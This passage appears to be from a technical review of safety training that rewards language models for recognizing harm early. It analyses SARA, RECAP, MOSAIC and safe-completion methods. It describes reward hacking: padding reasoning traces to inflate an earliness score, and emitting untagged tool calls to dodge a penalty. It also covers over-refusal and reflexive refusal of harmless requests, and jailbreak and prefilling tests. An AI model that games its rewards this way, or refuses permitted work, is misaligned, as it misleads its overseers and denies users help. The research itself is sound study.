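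If the classifier misses harmful tokens, the model can also earn more reward by continuing to produce them. Suppose each flagged token carries a penalty of 0.05 and each further harmful token raises the grader's score by 0.03. With perfect detection, the model earns the most reward by stopping immediately. If the classifier flags only half of the harmful tokens, the average penalty falls to 0.025 per harmful token, which is less than the 0.03 gain, so continuing increases the reward. False alarms have the opposite effect because they penalize long answers even when those answers are harmless.

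Requiring several flagged tokens before stopping a response reduces false alarms but delays the stop. The FineHarm classifier, used as an external filter, had a precision of about 0.84 and a recall of 0.99 when one flagged token ended a response, compared with 0.98 and 0.91 when ten were required. The Qwen team requires two flagged tokens in a row. If false alarms were independent and affected 1 per cent of tokens, a harmless 300-token answer would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, but only about a 3 per cent chance of two in a row. Real errors tend to cluster, so the improvement would be smaller.

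Classifiers may also be least accurate on the responses that matter most for timing, those that turn harmful partway through. On FineHarm, Qwen's largest streaming classifier, in strict mode, ranked a random harmful token above a random harmless one about 95 per cent of the time. On Ant Group's test set, where harm often follows a substantial safe passage, it did so 87 per cent of the time. Ant Group designed that test alongside a competing classifier, but the drop is plausible because a classifier can do well on many older datasets by reacting to the request or the opening words.

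The same errors affect recovery examples built from a detected boundary. *SafeRI* (2026) finds the point where a response turns from safe to unsafe, keeps the text before it, and has a stronger model write a short transition and a safe answer from there. A slightly late boundary trains the model to recover from a little harmful text, which may even be useful, but a boundary that is too early trains it to break off safe text.

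## Reinforcement learning experiments that reward early recognition of harm

C2-Syn builds its preference for early recovery into response pairs created before training. Reinforcement learning can instead reward timing in responses the model writes itself. Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models often reason unsafely and then answer safely. They developed Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment (SARA), a reinforcement learning method that gives a higher score the earlier the model recognizes in its reasoning that a request is harmful. SARA builds on RECAP, which scores only the final answer, so comparing the two helps show the effect of the extra reward.

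### RECAP: scoring only the answer

RECAP, the method from *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, gives the model a harmful request and the first 500 words of another model's reasoning, in which that other model has already begun to plan how to comply. The model being trained writes the rest of the reasoning and an answer, and a safety classifier scores the answer. Training updates the model only on the words it wrote itself. Half of the safety prompts come with a flawed opening like this, and the model writes all of the reasoning for the rest. Harmless requests come with an opening that leans towards refusing.

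The table gives the percentage of safe answers from DS-Llama-8B. "Ordinary" training used the same prompts and algorithm without the flawed openings.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (StrongReject) | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| The same, with unsafe reasoning prefilled | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Fortress (expert-written jailbreaks) | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 |

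The reward is the same as in ordinary training, so the gains come from changing where the model starts. The openings also have to be flawed. When the researchers supplied safe reasoning instead, the model did worse than with no openings, probably because it could earn the reward by continuing that reasoning. Adding flawed openings to half of the safety prompts worked better than adding them to all, because when every safety prompt had one, the model never practiced starting safely on its own.

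RECAP does not reward the model for recognizing harm early. A trace that plans the harmful act for forty sentences still receives full reward if the answer is a refusal.

A model trained with RECAP may not need to recover in its reasoning at all. When the researchers replaced its whole reasoning trace with unsafe reasoning, so that it wrote only the answer, it still answered safely 98.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.3 per cent after ordinary training. The rate was almost the same, 98.7 per cent, when they supplied only the opening of the trace, so the model can evidently refuse at the start of the answer even when the reasoning is unsafe. RECAP also changed the reasoning. On WildJailbreak prompts with no prefilling, 74.2 per cent of traces contained self-reflection, compared with 43.9 per cent after ordinary training.

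### The SARA reward

SARA splits the reasoning trace into $N$ sentences, numbered from 0. A language model looks for the first one that counts as safety-aware, meaning that it both recognizes the harm and acts on it. If that is sentence number $k^*$, the earliness score is

$$R_{\mathrm{SA}} = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}$$

Recognition in the first sentence scores 1. If no sentence qualifies, $k^*$ is set to $N$ and the score is 0. A separate safety classifier, IBM's Granite Guardian, gives the whole trace a score $R_{\mathrm{cot}}$ and the answer a score $R_{\mathrm{ans}}$, each between 0 and 1. The reward for a harmful request is

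$$R_{\mathrm{harm}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\mathrm{cot}}\,R_{\mathrm{SA}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\mathrm{ans}}$$

Suppose the trace has 20 sentences, the reasoning scores 0.9 and the answer scores 1. If the model recognizes the harm at sentence 4, the earliness score is 0.8 and the reward is 0.86. Recognition at sentence 16 lowers the earliness score to 0.2 and the reward to 0.59, and the reward is 0.50 if the model never recognizes the harm. Zhou and colleagues multiply the reasoning score by the earliness score because the classifier may give a moderate score, such as 0.3, to a trace in which the model goes along with a harmful request without spelling out instructions. The product is zero if the model never recognizes the harm in that trace.

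For harmless requests, the reward depends only on how fully the model answers, so timing plays no part.

The training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, compares four responses to each prompt. If all four answers score 1, an answer-only reward provides no gradient, but SARA can still give the responses different rewards. For example, suppose all four have reasoning scores of 0.9 and recognize the harm at sentences 0, 4, 8 and 16 of 20. Their rewards are then 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.59, and their advantages are +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. Timing can therefore determine the whole update once the model reliably gives safe answers.

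SARA still gives one score to the whole response, so the credit-assignment problem from the password example remains. In the latest of these four responses, even the sentence that recognizes the harm gets −1.52.

### Longer traces can score higher

The earliness score depends on where recognition falls relative to the length of the trace. Adding sentences after the recognition therefore raises $N$ and the score, even though the amount of harmful reasoning before it stays the same. In the table, the reasoning score is always 0.9 and the answer score is always 1.

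| First recognition ($k^*$) | Sentences in trace ($N$) | Earliness score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

A model that recognizes the harm at sentence 4 and ends its reasoning there gets the same reward as one that recognizes it at sentence 16 of 20. The first model would get a higher reward if it added 15 sentences about why the request is wrong. A model that plans the harmful act for 16 sentences can also make up for the delay with a long enough discussion of safety afterwards. Padding doesn't raise the reward only when the model recognizes the harm in its first sentence.

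Nothing else in the reward clearly discourages padding. Zhou and colleagues used no length penalty and turned off the KL penalty, and extra safe sentences might even raise the classifier's score for the trace. They don't report how long the traces were before or after training, so we can't tell whether the model padded them. The model could also raise its score by packing harmful planning into a few long sentences and splitting the safe part into many short ones, much as the mathematics model trained by Liu and colleagues split its steps. Dividing $k^*$ by a fixed number, such as 20, would remove the benefit of padding but not the benefit of long harmful sentences.

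The earliness score also doesn't change if the model later relapses, because $k^*$ marks only the first recognition. The model might reject the request in the first sentence of its trace and then plan the harmful act anyway. If that lowered the reasoning score to 0.3 but the answer was still safe, the reward would be 0.65, which is higher than the 0.59 for a trace in which the model first recognizes the harm at sentence 16 of 20 and stays safe from then on.

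Zhou and colleagues also don't report the average position of the first recognition, and the safety-aware rate doesn't measure it. The RECAP paper gives the positions of first self-reflections by quarter of the trace. Using each quarter's midpoint, the average is about 42 per cent of the way through, which would give an earliness score of about 0.58 if self-reflection counted as recognition. Without a matching figure for SARA, the evidence that its reward moved recognition earlier is the reward's design and a printed example about sabotaging an aircraft's navigation system. In that example, the SARA model follows the unsafe opening for a sentence, then writes "But wait" and refuses, while the RECAP model keeps planning until its answer.

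### Which part of the reward did what

Zhou and colleagues trained four copies of DS-Qwen3-8B that differed only in the reward for harmful requests. The training set had 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, half of them with flawed openings. Their answer-only version is a smaller rerun of RECAP, which originally used 5,000 prompts and 16 responses per prompt. The table shows results on 313 harmful requests with unsafe reasoning prefilled. "Agreement" is the percentage of responses in which the reasoning and the answer received the same verdict.

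| Reward | Safety-aware reasoning (%) | Safe answers (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4 | 87.9 | 66.8 |
| Answer only (RECAP) | 57.8 | 99.4 | 70.9 |
| Safety of the whole trace only | 64.2 | 99.4 | 84.4 |
| Earliness only | 71.6 | 93.3 | 81.5 |
| Full SARA reward | 75.1 | 97.4 | 85.3 |

Rewarding earliness alone raised safety-aware reasoning by 13.8 points over the answer-only reward but produced about 21 unsafe answers instead of two. This trade-off follows from the formula, in which nothing after the sentence that first recognizes harm affects the earliness score except the length of the trace. The harm horizon therefore falls at that sentence, and the model gets no direct training signal to keep its answer safe. Adding the other two scores reduced unsafe answers to about eight. The gain in safety-aware reasoning from 71.6 to 75.1 per cent amounts to 11 traces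 in one training run and could easily be chance.

On 500 ordinary harmful requests without prefilling, rewarding earliness hardly changed the rate of safety-aware reasoning. That rate was 71.4 per cent with the earliness reward and 71.0 per cent with the answer-only reward, while safe answers fell from 98.8 to 87.4 per cent. With the full reward, the rates were 72.8 per cent for safety-aware reasoning and 95.4 per cent for safe answers.

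The 13.8-point gain may come from rewarding recognition at all, rather than *early* recognition, because a trace that never recognizes the harm scores 0 and almost any trace that does scores more. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train another copy of the model with a score of 1 for recognition anywhere in the trace. If that copy also reached a safety-aware rate of 71.6 per cent, that would suggest timing had added little to the rate, though the copy might still recognize harm later in the trace. The C2-Syn experiment also lacks such a control.

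The judge that measured safety-aware reasoning had also supplied the training reward, so the models might have learned phrases that it accepts. Zhou and colleagues checked this with two judges not used in training. Under prefilling, SARA scored 15.3 and 18.2 points higher than RECAP with these judges, close to its 17.3-point lead with the original judge, so the gain in recognition looks real.

### Comparing the reward with the starting points

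A second ablation varies both the reward and the flawed openings, separating two changes that C2-Syn combined. The table shows safety-aware reasoning under prefilling, followed by safe answers.

| Training | DS-Qwen3-8B (%) | DS-Qwen2-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only reward, normal starts | 51.8 / 99.8 | 53.7 / 92.7 |
| Answer-only reward, half flawed openings | 57.8 / 99.4 | 70.9 / 99.0 |
| SARA reward, normal starts | 62.9 / 92.1 | 76.4 / 90.2 |
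| SARA reward, half flawed openings | 75.1 / 97.4 | 77.0 / 95.9 |

Both changes improved recognition. In the larger model, SARA's reward with normal starts did almost as well as both changes together, so practice with flawed openings added little to recognition once the reward covered the reasoning. That practice still made the answers safer. In the smaller model, the combination was clearly better than either change alone.

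On ordinary harmful requests, however, SARA's reward with normal starts produced safety-aware reasoning 89.0 per cent of the time in the smaller model and 90.2 per cent in the larger one, compared with 75.2 and 81.6 per cent for the answer-only reward. Adding flawed openings lowered SARA's figures to 72.8 and 80.4 per cent. A likely reason is that the model then had half as much practice at recognizing harm from the start. The flawed openings in the prefilling test came from the same model and procedure as those in training, so training on them may help less against unfamiliar text.

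With flawed openings, SARA's answers were slightly less safe than RECAP's in both models, with or without prefilling. SARA did about as well as RECAP against an attack that hijacks the model's safety reasoning. The two models answered safely 52 and 56 per cent of the time with SARA, and 50 and 56 per cent with RECAP. SARA's advantage is therefore in the reasoning, which matters a great deal if users can read the trace or an agent acts on it. If only the answer is used, these results slightly favor RECAP.

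### MOSAIC: refusing as an action

Timing matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because a refusal cannot undo a payment or an email that the agent has already sent. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a method called MOSAIC. At each turn the agent writes a plan, may add a separate safety check, and then calls a tool, gives a final answer or refuses. Refusing is a tool call like any other, except that it ends the task.

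The agent attempts each task four times during training. A judge, GPT-4o, compares the attempts in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one or declares a tie. A win earns 1 point and a tie 0.5, so each attempt scores between 0 and 3. The full reward also includes up to 2 points for correct formatting and a penalty for turns longer than 400 tokens. GRPO then updates the agent using this total. The safety score covers the whole attempt and includes no fixed reward per step, so it creates no termination bias.

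MOSAIC has no separate reward for refusing early, but its judge might still reward it, because the judge is told that an agent should "straight away refuse" a harmful task. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a harmful task. It refuses immediately in the first, after two harmful tool calls in the second, and after four in the third, and it completes the task in the fourth. A judge that favored earlier refusals would score the attempts 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the judge treated all refusals as equal, each would get 2 points and the completed task 0, so the reward would favor refusing but not refusing early. Agarwal and colleagues don't report when refusals occurred or how the judge ranked early and late ones.

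The researchers trained four open models and tested them on AgentHarm, a set of 440 harmful agent tasks. The harm score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the harmful task the agent carried out.

| Model | Harm score | Refused tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74 → 87 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86 → 89 |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94 → 88 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.02 → 0.03 | 98 → 98 |

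Only Qwen2.5-7B improved substantially, and Phi-4 became less safe. In six more training runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score ranged from 0.03 to 0.15 and the refusal rate from 75 to 94 per cent, so small changes in the other models could be due to chance.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much harm agents did before refusing. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 26 per cent of tasks and averaged a harm score of 0.58 on them. Those tasks account for about 0.15 of its overall score of 0.18, so the remaining 0.03 must come from tasks it did refuse. After training, the same calculation leaves about 0.02. Rounding makes both figures imprecise, but they suggest that agents usually refused before doing much harm. On this benchmark, rewarding earlier refusal could therefore reduce harm only slightly, because most of the remaining harm comes from tasks that the agent never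 refuses.

The separate safety check seems to matter more than whether the judge compares attempts in pairs or labels each one on its own. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the check from the training format, Qwen2.5-7B refused only 59 per cent of harmful tasks, below the range of all six repeat runs. With a judge that labelled each attempt on its own, it refused 79 per cent, within that range. Prompting can also have a large effect without any training. GPT-4o refused none of the harmful tasks as an ordinary tool-using agent, but 92 per cent when the researchers gave it the MOSAIC instructions and the refusal tool.

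### Whether judges can tell good refusals from bad ones

A reward like MOSAIC's can favor early refusal only if the judge reliably ranks it above late refusal. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models and reward models choose the better of two agent attempts. Their guidelines treat "late refusal", in which the agent makes progress towards harm before refusing, as a separate failure from unsafe compliance. General language models picked the better attempt in 41 to 85 per cent of the safety pairs, with GPT-5 scoring highest. Most reward models that give a single score did little better than guessing.

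Some judges failed to penalize a final violation after a series of harmless steps. Others preferred an agent that claimed to lack the right tools over one that refused on principle. The safety test had only 51 pairs, and Wang and colleagues don't give separate accuracy figures for late refusals. They also didn't test GPT-4o, the judge used in MOSAIC, so their results don't show how it handles timing. Still, the results are a reason to test a judge before using its verdicts as a reward, with pairs that differ only in when the agent refuses.

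Their guidelines also label the whole attempt by its worst unsafe episode. This is sensible for evaluation, but a reward based on it would resemble a first-harm scorer. Once an agent had taken a seriously harmful step, stopping would improve its score only if the next steps would have been worse.

### Stopping before the first tool call

Fixed rules can identify some early stops without a judge. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a simulated environment with a different rule for each type of request:

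- For a malicious request, the agent earns the reward only if it refuses clearly and makes no tool call.
- For a sensitive request, such as deleting files, it must ask the user for approval. The simulation answers yes or no at random, and the agent earns the reward only if it obeys.
- For an ordinary request, it must call the tool without asking for approval.

The first rule originally penalized only tool calls. The model learned to attempt these calls without the required tags, so Sha and colleagues added a classifier to check that the response was a refusal. The approval rule directly rewards pausing before a risky step, and the agent can't learn to expect approval because the answers are random.

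For malicious requests, the harm horizon falls at the first tool call. An agent that makes one harmful call and then refuses gets 0, the same as an agent that finishes the task. The agent therefore learns to refuse before acting but has no incentive to stop once it has started. It may need to stop partway through if the first call seems harmless and only its result reveals the danger. A penalty for each harmful call would preserve the incentive to stop, but it would require labeling every call instead of just the request.

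After training on the rules for user requests, a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 0.9 to 99.2 per cent on the researchers' own malicious requests and from 0 to 98.9 per cent on their sensitive requests. These high scores may partly reflect similar wording in the training requests and the tests, since a language model generated both. On an outside benchmark, which counted asking for approval as a success, the rate rose from 15.3 to 69.9 per cent. When training also covered malicious tool outputs, the rate reached only 50.1 per cent. A 14-billion-parameter model's rate fell further, from 88.8 to 43.5 per cent, so the added training seems to have made both models less cautious about user requests.

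## Evidence on whether early-stopping rewards cause reflexive refusal

A model that loses reward for each harmful sentence can get better at detecting harm, but it can also avoid the loss by refusing anything that looks risky. *Over-refusal* means refusing a request that the model should have answered. *Reflexive refusal* is over-refusal triggered by surface signs of danger, before the model has established whether the request is harmful.

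### How a penalty lowers the threshold for refusing

A small decision model, meant only as an illustration, shows where the pressure to refuse comes from. Suppose a request is harmful with probability $p$. Refusing at once earns 0. Continuing earns $u$ if the request is harmless. If it is harmful, the model writes $k$ harmful tokens before it stops, and each one costs $c$. Refusing is then the better choice when

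$$p > \frac{u}{u + ck}$$

With $u = 1$, $k = 10$ and $c = 0.05$, the model should refuse when the chance of harm exceeds 0.67. Raising $c$ to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 0.17, so the model should refuse even a request that is 80 per cent likely to be harmless.

The number of harmful tokens matters as much as the penalty for each. If the model learns to recover after two harmful tokens instead of ten, the threshold at the higher penalty rises from 0.17 to 0.5. A strong timing penalty is therefore riskiest for a model that recovers slowly. Developers can also subtract $w$ from the reward whenever the model refuses a harmless request, which changes the threshold to $(u+w)/(u+w+ck)$. With $w = 1$, the threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.29.

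The decision model leaves out the option of thinking first. SARA's earliness score penalizes thinking slightly. If the reasoning score is 0.9, recognizing the harm at sentence 4 of 20 instead of sentence 0 lowers the reward by 0.09. But SARA also trains on harmless requests, where a full answer earns 1 and a full refusal earns 0. If four sentences are enough to tell the two kinds of request apart, thinking first gives a higher expected reward than refusing immediately when $1-p > 0.09p$, where $p$ is the chance that the request is harmful. This holds when $p$ is below about 92 per cent. Without harmless requests in training, thinking first would never give a higher reward. The harmless requests therefore do more to prevent reflexive refusal than any adjustment to the timing score.

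Recovery training could also make harmless answers break off midway. If it raised the chance of writing "Sorry" in harmless text to 0.1 per cent per token, a 300-token answer would have a 26 per cent chance of an unwanted refusal.

### A reward that favored refusal in ambiguous cases

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. The first reward they tested deliberately favored refusal in ambiguous cases, and the second did not.

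| Type of case | First reward: refuse / answer | Second reward: refuse / answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 / −3.0 | +2.0 / −2.5 |
| Benign | −1.5 / +1.5 | −1.5 / +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 / +0.5 | −0.2 / +0.5 |

The second reward halves these values and adds up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference response. For ambiguous cases, the reference is an answer with a brief safety note. Both rewards also subtract 0.01 per word.

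Yao and colleagues present refusal rates only in a chart, which shows that ambiguous cases raise refusals, especially under the first reward. They give numbers only for a broader failure rate. A larger model judged each response and counted it as a failure if it refused needlessly, ignored the question, fell back on a stock refusal or otherwise looked safe at the expense of being correct. The table shows how that rate changed from the first reward to the second.

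| Model size | Clear cases only (%) | With ambiguous cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 42.6 → 25.5 | 48.1 → 30.6 |
| 4 billion parameters | 33.2 → 16.6 | 39.3 → 19.9 |

Failures fell a great deal, and they also fell on clear cases in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models. The first reward made many responses worse, even in the largest model. After training with it, 54.9 per cent of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses scored lower with the judge than those from before reinforcement learning, compared with 26.4 per cent under the second reward.

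But the change in the reward values for ambiguous cases explains little of the improvement. When training and testing used only clear cases, the smallest model's failure rate still fell by 17.1 points, compared with 17.5 points when ambiguous cases were included. The change in the values for clear cases hardly affected the incentive to refuse either. A model unsure whether a case is benign or risky should refuse when the chance of risk exceeds 33 per cent under the first reward, and 36 per cent under the second reward's values.

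That leaves the points for matching the reference as the likely main cause. They were probably needed in ambiguous cases too. After halving, the second reward gives answering only 0.35 more than refusing, while the length penalty takes 0.9 more from a 100-word answer than from a ten-word refusal. Without the matching points, refusing would still have scored higher, which is the termination bias that per-token penalties create.

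Yao and colleagues attribute the extra failures in ambiguous settings to the reward rather than the difficulty of the cases, but their results only weakly support this. Adding ambiguous cases raised the smallest model's failure rate by 5.5 points under the first reward and by 5.1 under the second, even though the second no longer favored refusing them. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the increase was 6.1 points under the first reward and 3.3 under the second.

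A separate stress test gave 5 points to one exact refusal sentence and a negative score to most other responses, whether or not the request was risky. Failure rates were 48 to 53 per cent with GRPO and 67 to 68 per cent with RLOO. With DAPO, the variant of GRPO that SARA uses, the rate was 67.2 per cent in the smallest model and 45.5 per cent at 8 billion parameters. The algorithm therefore affects how strongly a model learns to exploit a bad reward.

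None of these rewards depended on when the model refused. The results confirm that a model can learn to refuse too much when the reward favors refusal, but whether a timing reward causes this depends on the rest of its design.

### How surface cues come to trigger refusals

A model can also learn reflexive refusal from its training examples. Over-refusal often affects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program.

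Less obvious wording can have the same effect. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studies the harmless language that accompanies harmful requests in safety training. It uses GPT-4o to remove the openly harmful words from a request, and calls what remains a *refusal trigger*. For example, "Write an urgent email that tricks a colleague into revealing a password" might become "Write an urgent email to a colleague". The harmless requests that the model refused were closer to such triggers in its internal representations than the harmless requests it answered.

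The wording of training responses also affects how often models refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on responses that explained the problem with a request but contained no explicit refusal. Adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every response, with no other change to the data, produced models that refused more harmless requests. The models probably learned to associate the fixed opening with refusing, even though its words are neutral.

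This is a reason to be cautious about recovery training that relies on a single phrase. DeRTa relies heavily on the word "sorry", while C2-Syn uses 16 different phrases. The results on harmless requests fit this explanation, but the two methods differ in many other ways.

### Results on harmless requests

Researchers mostly measure reflexive refusal with two benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that look dangerous, along with harmful ones for contrast. OR-Bench contains harmless requests that models tend to refuse, including a hard subset of roughly 1,000 that are difficult even for strong models. For agents, AgentHarm pairs each harmful task with a harmless one that differs only in intent.

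In the table, "answered" means the model did not refuse, except in the C2-Syn row, which gives the share of appropriate responses. DeRTa is compared with ordinary safety training on the same requests.

| Training | Prefers earlier recovery or recognition? | Test | Answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2-Syn, Llama3-8B-Instruct | Yes | XSTest | 88.5 → 94.0 |
| SARA, DS-Qwen3-8B | Yes | OR-Bench-hard | 67.6 → 91.2 |
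| SARA, DS-Qwen3-8B | Yes | XSTest | 66.5 → 88.0 |
| SARA, DS-Qwen2-14B | Yes | OR-Bench-hard | 97.8 → 96.8 |
| SARA, DS-Qwen2-14B | Yes | XSTest | 92.7 → 93.8 |
| RECAP, DS-Qwen3-8B | No | OR-Bench-hard | 67.6 → 67.0 |
| RECAP, DS-Qwen2-14B | No | OR-Bench-hard | 97.8 → 99.6 |
| DeRTa, Llama 3 70B | No | XSTest | 81.2 → 36.0 |
| DeRTa with added XSTest examples | No | XSTest | 81.2 → 82.0 |
| MOSAIC, Qwen2.5-7B | No explicit reward | AgentHarm | 87 → 85 |
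| MOSAIC, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | No explicit reward | AgentHarm | 87 → 77 |
| MOSAIC, Phi-4 | No explicit reward | AgentHarm | 57 → 81 |
| MOSAIC, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | No explicit reward | AgentHarm | 66 → 61 |
| Reset training | No | None of these | – |

In this small set of experiments, the two methods that reward earlier recovery or recognition caused no large increase in refusals. The worst over-refusal came from DeRTa, which does not favour early recovery but made the model refuse 64 per cent of XSTest's harmless requests.

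#### SARA

SARA's seemingly reassuring results don't test the earliness reward alone. Half of its 2,000 training requests are harmless ones chosen because models tend to refuse them. For these, Zhou and colleagues use a separate reward based on another language model's rating of each answer, from 0 (fully helpful) to 10 (complete refusal). As in RECAP, the model starts from overly cautious reasoning on some of these requests, so it practices overriding an unnecessary refusal. This training should reduce over-refusal regardless of the reward used for harmful requests.

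The comparison with RECAP is more informative because it uses the same 2,000 requests. On OR-Bench-hard, the smaller model answered 91.2 per cent of requests with SARA and 67.0 per cent with RECAP, while the larger model answered 96.8 per cent with SARA and 99.6 per cent with RECAP. If both methods used the same reward for harmless requests, rewarding earliness may have slightly increased refusals in the larger model, by about 28 per 1,000 requests. There is no obvious reason why rewarding early recognition of harm would make the smaller model answer so many more harmless requests, so a difference between training runs may explain part of that gap.

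The version of SARA that rewarded only earliness would be a better test of whether such rewards cause reflexive refusal, but the comparison of reward versions used only harmful requests. Testing the models from that comparison on OR-Bench and XSTest would help, although they too were trained on harmless requests. Measuring the full effect would also require varying the number of harmless requests in training.

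Safety training can cause over-refusal even without a timing reward, as happened with other methods in the same comparison. SafeChain and SafePath both train a model to imitate safe examples. The larger model answered 97.8 per cent of OR-Bench-hard requests before this training, 69.3 per cent after SafeChain and 66.1 per cent after SafePath. SafePath trained on the same 2,000 requests as SARA, so including harmless requests in the training data does not guarantee that a model will answer them.

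#### MOSAIC

MOSAIC gave mixed results. Refusals of harmless tasks rose by 2, 10 and 5 percentage points in the three Qwen models and fell by 24 points in Phi-4. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless tasks helps to show whether a model became more cautious overall or better at telling the two apart. With training, this gap grew from 61 to 72 points in Qwen2.5-7B and from 51 to 69 in Phi-4, although Phi-4 refused fewer harmful tasks. It shrank from 73 to 66 points in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 64 to 59 in the larger one. MOSAIC therefore made two models better at distinguishing harmful tasks from harmless ones and made the other two worse at it.

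The option to refuse may explain more of the refusals of harmless tasks than the reward does. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the MOSAIC instructions and refusal tool without training them. Neither model refused any harmless tasks as an ordinary agent, but with these additions GPT-4o refused 19 per cent of them and GPT-5 refused 24 per cent. The separate safety check also seems to make agents more cautious. Qwen2.5-7B trained without it refused 7 per cent of harmless tasks instead of 15, but it also refused far fewer harmful ones.

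An agent that rarely refuses harmless tasks may still do them poorly. On the tasks each model attempted, Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 0.51 to 0.61, while the largest model's fell from 0.84 to 0.81. As with the harm scores, changes of a few points may be due to chance.

#### Reset training and DeRTa

Models trained to reset rarely do so on ordinary requests, but Zhang and colleagues did not test harmless requests that look dangerous. With this training, MT-Bench scores out of 10 rose from 6.68 to 7.12 for Llama 3 8B and fell from 5.20 to 4.96 for Gemma 2 2B. MT-Bench consists mostly of ordinary questions about subjects such as writing and mathematics, so a model could do well on it and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.

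A needless reset is also less harmful than a needless refusal, because the model can still answer after the reset. The proportion of training data that concerns safety seems to matter too. It was only about 10 per cent in the main experiment, and raising it to half in preliminary tests made the models much less helpful without a meaningful gain in safety.

DeRTa provides the clearest evidence that developers can reduce over-refusal after causing it. When Yuan and colleagues added 200 XSTest examples to the training data, the refusal rate on the remaining examples was 18.0 per cent, close to the 18.8 per cent from ordinary safety training. The average success rate of six attacks rose from 8.8 to 13.2 per cent, still far below the 70.6 per cent for ordinary safety training.

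This test is easier than it appears because the training and test requests come from the same benchmark and resemble each other. If all 200 added examples were harmless, only 50 harmless requests remained for testing, so a refusal rate of 18 per cent means nine refusals. A test on OR-Bench would have shown whether the model had learned to judge requests in general or only to recognize XSTest's style.

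### Remedies and their limits

#### Paired requests and conditional rewards

The simplest remedy is to train on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, so that surface wording no longer predicts which response scores higher. For example, a developer could pair a request for a phishing email with a request for a staff notice that warns about phishing. Both mention passwords and urgent messages, but the model should write only the notice. If a phrase appears equally often in harmful and harmless requests, the model has to use something else to decide whether to refuse.

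Full coverage is difficult because developers can pair only the triggers they think of, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* suggests that ordinary phrases can act as triggers too. Labels also become unreliable when the two requests in a pair are too similar, because the harmful request may differ from the harmless one only in an intention that the user never states.

A conditional reward, like SARA's, applies the timing score only to requests labelled harmful and rewards helpfulness on the rest. This removes the direct incentive to stop early on harmless requests. But the model receives only the request during training, not the label, so when it is unclear which reward applies, the choice between answering and refusing still depends on a threshold like the one above. Mislabelling makes this worse, because a harmless request labelled harmful trains the model to refuse it quickly.

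Some requests are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained to either answer or refuse. The model gave full technical details when a question about igniting a pyrotechnic material sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when the same question sounded slightly more suspicious. The information was equally dangerous either way, so a reward based on the request's apparent intent had taught the model to respond to wording.

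#### Safe completions

OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, judges the response instead of classifying the request. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives response $i$ the reward

$$r_i = h_i s_i$$

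where $h_i$ measures helpfulness and $s_i$ measures safety, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for it. A bare refusal may be perfectly safe but scores low on helpfulness. A refusal that offers useful alternatives can score well on both.

The middle option changes the threshold model by giving an unsure language model an alternative to answering in full or refusing. In an example with invented scores, a full answer scores 1 if the request is harmless and 0 if it is harmful, while a high-level answer scores 0.7 either way. A refusal with alternatives scores 0.3 on a harmless request and 0.8 on a harmful one. The best choice is then a full answer when the chance of harm is below 30 per cent, a high-level answer between 30 and 80 per cent, and a refusal above that.

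Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise similar models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on *dual-use* requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. The researchers also report that it was more helpful and that its remaining mistakes were less severe. OpenAI used the method in GPT-5.

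The example responses changed along with the reward formula, so the experiment does not show that the formula alone produced the gains. The helpfulness figures also leave out unsafe responses, so the two models' averages may cover different sets of requests. The method does not specifically reward early recovery either. Once a violation is severe enough for a safety score of 0, the method works like a first-harm scorer, so the model has an incentive to stop only while the violation is less severe than that.

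Later work has tried to make refusals more useful while keeping them clear. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between what a model refuses and what it answers, but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This could make a mistaken refusal less frustrating. But if the boundary really stays the same, the model will still refuse the same harmless requests.

### When finishing is better than stopping

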